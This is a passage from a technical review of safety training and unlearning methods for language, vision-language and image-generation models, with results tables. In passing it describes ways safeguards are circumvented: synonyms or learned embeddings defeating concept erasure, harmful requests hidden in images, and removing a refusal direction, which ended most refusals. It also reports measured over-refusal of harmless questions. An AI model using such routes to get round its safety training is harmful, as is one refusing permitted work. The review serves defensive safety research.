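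Zhao and colleagues also tracked over-refusal on Gemma 2 2B during ten epochs of training. Most of the protection against forced openings appeared in the first epoch, and further training often reduced over-refusal while keeping that protection. A model whose training stops early may therefore refuse more harmless questions than it needs to. The refusal rates aren't comparable between the two studies, since the baseline Llama models, which had none of the added safety training, refused about 4% in one and 41% in the other.

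### Forgetting too little and forgetting too much

The same two failures are easier to measure in work on removing facts. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call it *under-forgetting* when a removed fact reappears in response to a different question, and *over-forgetting* when unrelated knowledge is lost along with the fact.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained to forget 25 facts about the Challenger space shuttle disaster, first with a narrow dataset and then with a broad one. The narrow dataset contained direct questions about each fact. The broad one also contained reversed versions of the questions, and its retain examples included the shuttle's other flights, questions with the same sentence pattern and unrelated uses of the word "Challenger". The table gives the percentage of facts that the model still revealed in response to at least one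 test question, and its accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep.

| Method | Facts left, narrow data | Facts left, broad data | Kept knowledge, narrow data | Kept knowledge, broad data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 100 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| GA with retain loss | 16 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 100 | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 0 | 47.1 | 50.5 |

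Switching NPO from the narrow to the broad training set made more difference than switching between any two methods trained on the broad set, excluding RMU. Much of NPO's improvement came on reverse questions, which the broad set had taught directly. A better measure of transfer uses indirect questions, which need an extra step of reasoning and appeared in neither training set. Direct and indirect questions together elicited 28% of the facts after narrow training and 12% after broad training.

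JensUn++, proposed by Peleg and colleagues, trains the model to refuse, even after part of the old answer, rather than directly penalising that answer. It also trains the model to match the original model's predictions on the retain set. When they removed four topics in sequence, JensUn++ left 3% of the facts and produced no gibberish, while NPO left 29% of the facts and produced 25% gibberish. Having a known good answer helped here, though JensUn++ also balances its losses differently.

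Training on the narrow data also made the models forget related facts they should have kept. Accuracy on questions about the shuttle's history other than the disaster fell from 44% to 16% with NPO and to zero with GA, RMU and JensUn++. If harms behave like facts, a developer needs varied wordings of each harmful request, along with harmless questions that differ from it in only one way. Strongly suppressed models also refused harmless questions of this kind too often.

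### From one language to another

A model may refuse a request in English and comply in another language. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured how unlearning spreads across 174 combinations of language and script. They stopped each of three methods once it had removed about 95% of the target knowledge in the training language, which makes the comparison fairer than most. All three use only bad examples in the forget loss, and the targets were facts, not harms.

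| Method | Average removed in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| GA with retain loss | 110.5% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| RMU | 63.5% | 18.0% |

GA's effect spread furthest, but a figure above 100% means that it pushed the answers below the level of a model that had never learned them. The effect of SimNPO, the variant of NPO without a reference model, spread less and didn't overshoot on average. Unlearning could fail to carry over even to the same question in a different script. After unlearning with Hindi questions in Latin letters, the model still gave the answer a probability of 0.955, down from 0.984, when the same question was in Hindi script.

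Transfer is weaker still when a model has learned the facts separately in several languages. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model had learned the facts in English, Chinese and Russian. Unlearning them in English lowered its score for the facts by 93 points in English, but by only 9 in Chinese and 4 in Russian.

Training against toxicity in one language, by contrast, can reduce it in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on English pairs alone and cut the share of toxic continuations from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages in a small multilingual model. They attribute this to feedforward layers that serve many languages. The difference in transfer should not be credited to the use of pairs, because the task differs as well. Toxicity is a general tendency that a model can express in the same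 way in every language, while a model may retrieve a fact differently in each one.

Some apparent transfer may also be damage to the model. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning stereotypes in almost any language made answers in Japanese more neutral but made the model worse at predicting Japanese text.

### Steering vectors and unfamiliar harms

Many tests of steering vectors don't address unseen harms. *SafeSteer* (2025), for example, builds a separate vector for each category of harm and tests it on new prompts from the same category.

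Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering this question in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They built one vector from each of eleven sets of prompts. Ten sets contained requests that a model should decline or can't properly answer, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. The eleventh contained harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. Each vector was the difference in means between 32 prompts from the set and 32 that a model should simply answer. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

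They then tried every vector on the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the models refused exactly half of each kind before steering. With the hate-speech vector, Llama 3 8B refused every prompt. The vector from requests that treat the model as a person raised refusals to 88% of the harmful prompts and 85% of the harmless ones. Across all vectors and three models, overall accuracy stayed between 47% and 54%, close to chance.

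The effect therefore extended to harms absent from the examples, but it extended almost equally to harmless requests. These results come from high strength settings, and Joad and colleagues report that refusals of both kinds of request also rose together as they increased the strength. The choice of category mostly affected the wording of the refusal.

Removing a direction from the activations affected other categories of request much less than adding one did. In Qwen 7B, removing the direction for requests that treat the model as a person ended refusals on only 1.3% of the harmful prompts the model had refused before. Removing a direction built from all eleven categories together ended refusals on 87.1% of them.

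## Do the same differences appear in image and vision-language models?

Several of the same differences appear in these models. In vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, negative preference optimization (NPO) again tends to damage other knowledge less than gradient ascent (GA). In image generators, paired losses still need added terms to protect ordinary images, and a negative-only loss can work well when combined with a retain loss. The biggest difference from language models is that a developer can create a pair by editing an unsafe image into a safe one that matches it in most other respects.

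### How a diffusion model makes an image

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, following a text prompt, until an image remains. To train one, developers take an image x₀ and mix in random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ × x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) × ε

Here t is the noise level, and αₜ shrinks towards zero as the noise increases. The network sees the noisy image xₜ and the prompt, and predicts the noise. Its *denoising error* is

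E = ‖ε − predicted noise‖²

An image's probability is harder to compute than a text answer's, because a diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisier images, and the exact probability has to account for all of them. But low denoising errors guarantee a high lower bound on the image's log-probability, so researchers compare these errors instead of log-probabilities.

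In 2023, Wallace and colleagues used this substitution to turn direct preference optimization (DPO) into Diffusion-DPO. For a preferred image x⁺ and a rejected image x⁻, with a frozen reference model as before, the loss is

−log σ(−β[(E(x⁺) − E_ref(x⁺)) − (E(x⁻) − E_ref(x⁻))])

Suppose the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images both start at 0.10 and β is 100. If the error on the preferred image falls to 0.09 and the error on the rejected one rises to 0.14, the Diffusion-DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.007. The loss falls by the same amount if the errors rise to 0.12 and 0.17, although the model has then become worse at denoising both images, a weakness Diffusion-DPO shares with DPO.

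### An unsafe image and its edited copy

*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2024) argues for training on pairs of bad and good images. Its example is a model trained not to produce a picture of a naked woman in a forest. Nothing in the picture marks nudity as the problem, so the model may also lose its ability to draw women or forests.

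The method, DUO, first generates an unsafe image from the prompt "naked". It then adds noise to the image, 75% of the way to pure noise, and denoises it with the prompt "dressed" while steering away from "naked". This editing technique, SDEdit, keeps the coarse layout, so the two images differ mainly in nudity. Generating a new image from a safe prompt often changed unrelated details too. DUO then runs Diffusion-DPO with the edited copy as the preferred image.

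Park and colleagues used DUO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, on 256 images. Nearly 90% of attempts to extract nudity with adversarial prompts or learned prompt tokens then failed. They also measured image quality on ordinary captions with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). FID was 13.52 before training and 13.59 after DUO with β = 250. ESD, UCE and SPM, which suppress a concept through its name, had FIDs between 13.95 and 14.07. With DUO, a score for how well images match their captions fell only from 30.95 to 30.84.

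This comparison favours training on images over training on prompts, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of pairs, because no run used the unsafe images alone. Methods based on prompts are at a disadvantage because attackers can replace a forbidden word with a synonym or a meaningless string that has the same effect. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) likewise reports that these methods perform poorly when the input is a learned embedding instead of ordinary text.

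The pairs alone also failed to preserve the model's other images. DUO includes an extra loss that keeps the model's prediction for pure noise close to the original model's. Without this loss, images for ordinary captions became unrecognisable at low values of β. Park and colleagues apply the loss only to pure noise because that input contains no unsafe image, so the loss is less likely to preserve what they want to remove.

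Training strength mattered as much here as in language models. When the target was violence, FID was 13.37 at β = 1000 and 18.28 at β = 500. Violence was also harder to remove than nudity, so Park and colleagues had to train separate adapters for blood, suffering, guns and horror, then merge them.

### What should the good image be?

Safety training for language models usually treats a refusal as the good answer. An image generator could learn to produce an equivalent, such as a black image. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared this option with a safe image matched to the unsafe one.

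A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts and then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part. The image generator generated an image from each version. The loss applies Diffusion-DPO to each pair of images twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe one, and prefers the safe image both times. The term with the safe prompt is meant to preserve ordinary image generation.

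The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. These FID scores come from fewer captions than DUO's, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

| Preferred image for an unsafe prompt | Unsafe outputs | FID | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 51% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Unsafe image with a warning sign on top | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Matching safe image | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
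| Matching safe image, without the safe-prompt loss | 16% | 74.8 | 30.8 |

The matching image gave the lowest rate of unsafe outputs by a wide margin, but the warning sign scored slightly better on both measures of image quality. A black image differs from the unsafe one in every respect, so the contrast contains little information about which part was unsafe. The last row supports the finding from DUO that training on even well-matched pairs benefits from a term that protects ordinary use.

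AlignGuard also produced fewer unsafe images than ESD on two sets of prompts written by people (11% against 25% on one, 16% against 21% on the other). But AlignGuard trained on thousands of image pairs, while ESD and the other baselines received only the names of seven broad categories, because they collapsed when Liu and colleagues tried to use them to remove all 723 concepts.

The researchers trained one adapter per category of harm before merging them, so each adapter can be tested on unseen harms. The adapter trained on hate reduced unsafe sexual images from 54% to 11%, while the one trained on sexual content reduced them to 16%. Averaged over all seven categories, every adapter reduced unsafe images from 51% to 23% or less. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories share visual features, such as blood in pictures of both violence and self-harm.

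### Removal without a good image

ESD needs neither a good image nor a bad one. It uses the concept's name and the model's own predictions. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) gives a loss of this kind, which trains the model's noise prediction for concept c towards

ε(x) − (ε(x, c) − ε(x))

where ε(x) is the original model's prediction without a prompt and ε(x, c) is its prediction with the concept as the prompt. If one number in the prediction is 2 without the prompt and 5 with it, the target is −1. The model learns to go as far away from the concept as it used to go towards it. This gives the loss a definite stopping point, which GA lacks, but the target doesn't come from any acceptable image.

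Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared ESD with paired methods on generators that need only a few denoising steps. Their own paired method, CePU, measures how much the model's prediction of the finished image changes between neighbouring noise levels, instead of the denoising error, which they found unreliable in such models. CePU also has a retain loss.

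The table shows the percentage of nudity detections that each method removed on adversarial prompts. "Change" is the LPIPS score, which measures how different harmless images look after training (zero means identical).

| Method | Trains on | DreamShaper, removed | DreamShaper, change | SD-Turbo, removed | SD-Turbo, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | Concept name | 92.8 | 0.287 | 67.6 | 0.089 |
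| ESD-u, some weights | Concept name | 79.2 | 0.274 | 96.2 | 0.479 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Image pairs | 91.7 | 0.077 | 93.2 | 0.157 |
| DUO | Image pairs | 90.4 | 0.054 | 88.8 | 0.084 |
| AlignGuard | Image pairs | 93.0 | 0.101 | 98.2 | 0.137 |
| CePU | Image pairs | 95.8 | 0.083 | 99.3 | 0.079 |

On DreamShaper, ESD and Diffusion-DPO removed about the same amount of nudity, but ESD changed harmless images almost four times as much. This favours training on image pairs, as Diffusion-DPO does. A changed image isn't necessarily worse, but ESD also weakened the match between images and captions more than Diffusion-DPO did.

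The advantage was less reliable when the target was a celebrity's face. Diffusion-DPO and a version of ESD that trains only the layers linking text to image both removed Angelina Jolie completely from DreamShaper. The rate at which a detector recognised other celebrities in their own pictures fell from 68% to 9% after Diffusion-DPO, to 20% after ESD and to 55% after CePU. So pairs alone did not protect similar faces, and CePU may have done better partly because of its retain loss.

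Objects such as churches and golf balls have no obvious safe counterpart, so to remove them Patel and colleagues dropped the preferred image from their loss, much as NPO drops the preferred answer from DPO, and kept the retain loss. They removed ten kinds of object from DreamShaper, one at a time. On average, a classifier's accuracy on pictures of the removed object fell from 64% to zero, while its accuracy on the other objects fell only from 62% to 61%. With ESD-u, accuracy on the other objects was 37%. As in the experiments on invented authors, a bounded negative-only loss with a retain loss removed the target without much damage elsewhere.

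After a concept is erased, a model can still have high accuracy on other objects even though closely related concepts are damaged. In an example from *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), erasing "car" left "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" affected "red bus". Erasure can therefore remove too little or too much, as it did with facts in language models.

### A second model to steer away from

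In language models, negative preference optimization trains a single model away from bad outputs. *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different method, which trains a second model to produce images that people dislike, then steers the main model away from the second during generation.

The steering uses *classifier-free guidance*, a standard part of image generation. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction with the user's prompt c and another with an empty or negative prompt c′, and combines them:

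guided prediction = (ω + 1) × ε(x, c) − ω × ε(x, c′)

This equals the prediction with the prompt plus ω times the difference between the two predictions, so it amplifies that difference, as a steering vector does. Normally one model makes both predictions, but in Diffusion-NPO the disliked-image model makes the subtracted prediction.

Wang and colleagues train the second model without new data, by swapping the labels in existing preference pairs or inverting a reward model's score. The basic method therefore uses pairs of outputs to train a model on reversed preferences, and a pair of models to steer by the difference between them.

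The two models must remain similar. If their predictions were independent noise, each with variance 1, the guided prediction would have variance 2ω² + 2ω + 1, which is 98.5 at ω = 6.5. Wang and colleagues therefore set the second model's weights to

θ + aη + bδ

where θ is the original weights, η is the change from ordinary preference training, δ is the change from reversed preferences, and a and b lie between 0 and 1. Including some of η keeps the second model close to the main one.

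The table shows scores from automatic judges trained to predict human preferences.

| Model | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20.75 | 0.106 | 5.54 |
| With Diffusion-NPO | 21.26 | 0.203 | 5.67 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Diffusion-DPO | 20.98 | 0.112 | 5.51 |
| With Diffusion-NPO | 21.58 | 0.310 | 5.76 |

Learning from disliked images therefore improved results even after the main model had trained on the same kind of preferences. The gains were smaller on the larger SDXL model, where adding this step after Diffusion-DPO raised PickScore from 22.57 to 22.69. In video generation, most scores improved, but one version lowered the aesthetic score for videos of people. These tests measure visual appeal and fidelity to the prompt, so they don't show whether the same steering would prevent unsafe images.

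*Self-NPO* (2025) removes the need for preference labels. It trains the second model on the original model's own partly finished samples, which makes the second model slightly worse at drawing, and then steers away from that model's output. On SDXL, this raised PickScore from 22.06 to 22.26, about the same as Diffusion-NPO's 22.25. On HPSv2.1, another automatic score, it gained only about a fifth as much as Diffusion-NPO. Some of the benefit therefore comes from subtracting any weaker but similar model, and some seems to depend on what people dislike. The multiple-choice results with Likra showed a similar split.

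### Making a vision-language model forget a person

A vision-language model usually converts an image into vectors that a language model can process alongside text. It then generates its answer one token at a time, so the losses from the earlier sections apply unchanged.

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, tested GA and NPO in this setting. They invented 500 people, each with a synthetic face and a written profile, and fine-tuned two models on all of them. They then made each model forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the people. GPT-4o rated the factual accuracy of the models' answers from 1 to 10. The table gives results for forgetting 5%.

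| Model | Training | Forgotten people | Other invented people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Before unlearning | 6.78 | 6.41 | 5.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | GA | 3.38 | 2.97 | 3.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | NPO | 3.41 | 4.38 | 4.63 |
| Idefics2 8B | Before unlearning | 6.22 | 6.51 | 5.75 |
| Idefics2 8B | GA | 2.90 | 3.81 | 2.62 |
| Idefics2 8B | NPO | 4.87 | 4.57 | 4.05 |

In LLaVA, GA and NPO both lowered the score for the forgotten people by about 3.4 points. NPO lowered the score for the other invented people by 2.0 points, while GA lowered it by 3.4, so GA wasn't selective at all by this measure. NPO's advantage is less clear on fill-in-the-blank questions, where it forgot less than GA. In Idefics2, NPO also forgot less by the measure in the table.

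NPO had an advantage over GA in this benchmark because it used a reference model fine-tuned only on the people to be kept, which had never learned the facts to be forgotten. GA had no such reference. The benchmark also has no paired objective, so its results can't show whether adding good answers would have protected more.

### Easy negatives in image captioning

There is evidence from captioning about DPO, a paired loss, in a vision-language model. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* argues that DPO's push against easy negatives (rejected captions to which the model already assigns very low probability) fades too slowly. When the model favours the right caption with 80% confidence, the push still has 40% of its starting strength.

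The proposed remedy multiplies the rejected caption's term in the DPO loss by a *cooling weight*:

σ((average log-probability per token − floor) / τ)

With the paper's default settings, a floor of −3 and τ = 1, a caption whose tokens have a typical probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.25% gets about 0.05. Before this stage, the model trains on good captions with a mild penalty on bad ones, and the penalty stops once the bad captions are unlikely enough.

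On a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, supervised training scored 136.5 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions. DPO scored 136.9 and the full method 142.6. DPO also did slightly worse than supervised training on two general image-understanding tests. In a separate test, DPO often gave the most likely token more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50% to 60% under the cooled version. This concentration of probability fits the squeezing effect more directly than a low caption score would.

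In the ablations, fixing the cooling weight at a constant reduced CIDEr by 1.1 points, while skipping the gentler first stage reduced it by 5.0 and including the easiest negatives reduced it by 5.2. The cooling weight therefore mattered less than the other two choices, although the abstract names it as the main source of the improvement. The results support leaving out bad examples that the model has already rejected more strongly than they support any particular formula for reducing their weight. They concern captions, so they don't show how the method would affect harmful answers.

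### Does text-only training protect against images?

An attacker can put a harmful request in a picture to get around safety training that used only text. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning on text alone also protects against such attacks. They trained only LLaVA's language model, using GA on harmful answers, ordinary training on refusals, and a KL retain loss.

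Harmful replies from LLaVA-1.5 fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set of attacks that combined text and images, and from 37.5% to 1.8% on another set. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the model's structure, in which every image passes through the language model before any answer appears. If training lowers the probability of the harmful answer itself, the form of the request matters less, as with adversarial prompts in text.

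They also trained with images from FigStep, a dataset in which harmful requests appear as text inside pictures. On the first set of attacks, 61.1% of replies were still harmful after refusal training with these images, compared with 28.5% when training also included GA. This resembles the benefit of combining refusals with a penalty in language models, although the two runs also used different losses to preserve normal behaviour. Text-only unlearning did better than both, but it used a different collection of harmful requests. Refusal training on a more varied image dataset reduced harmful replies to 7.9%, so the variety of the training data probably explains part of the difference.

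In related work, *SEA-Guard* (2026) tested a safety classifier, a model that judges whether a conversation is safe. Although the classifier learned only from text, it was the best of the models compared in six of seven settings with images. However, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found that unlearning carried over only partly between text and images, and more weakly from images to text than the reverse.

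Liu and colleagues' experiments on invented people suggest that some of this transfer is general damage. Text-only GA harmed LLaVA's written answers about the forgotten people more than GA on text and images did, even when the question included a picture. It also did more harm to answers about everyone else. On multiple-choice questions with pictures, GA on both text and images caused more forgetting.

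None of these studies of transfer compares a paired loss with a negative-only one on the same data. They also tested only text and images, so they don't show whether the two losses would differ in audio or speech models.

### What depends on the medium

Squeezing depends on probabilities that add up to one, so it appears in vision-language models that write text but has no direct counterpart in a diffusion model. A diffusion model's noise prediction is a list of numbers with no fixed sum. When training pushes the prediction away from an unsafe image, it can move towards a different image or towards no recognisable image. Park and colleagues saw the second outcome in the DUO model, even though it had learned from pairs. The model produced corrupted pictures when attackers used its gradients to search for a way around its training.

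Closely matched pairs are also easier to make for images than for text. SDEdit can change a person's clothes while keeping the pose, background and lighting, whereas a harmful answer and a refusal usually differ in much more than the harm. The nearest equivalent in text is GPT-4 Turbo's minimal revisions, which improved results in one earlier comparison of paired losses.

Closely matching good and bad examples carries a risk for images as well as text. Two images that share most of their content probably have similar gradients, and DPO can make good answers less likely when gradients are similar. Training against the unsafe image could then make the model worse at drawing its safe copy. The image-quality scores for DUO and AlignGuard can't rule this out, because they measure images generated from ordinary captions, and both methods include terms that protect ordinary images.
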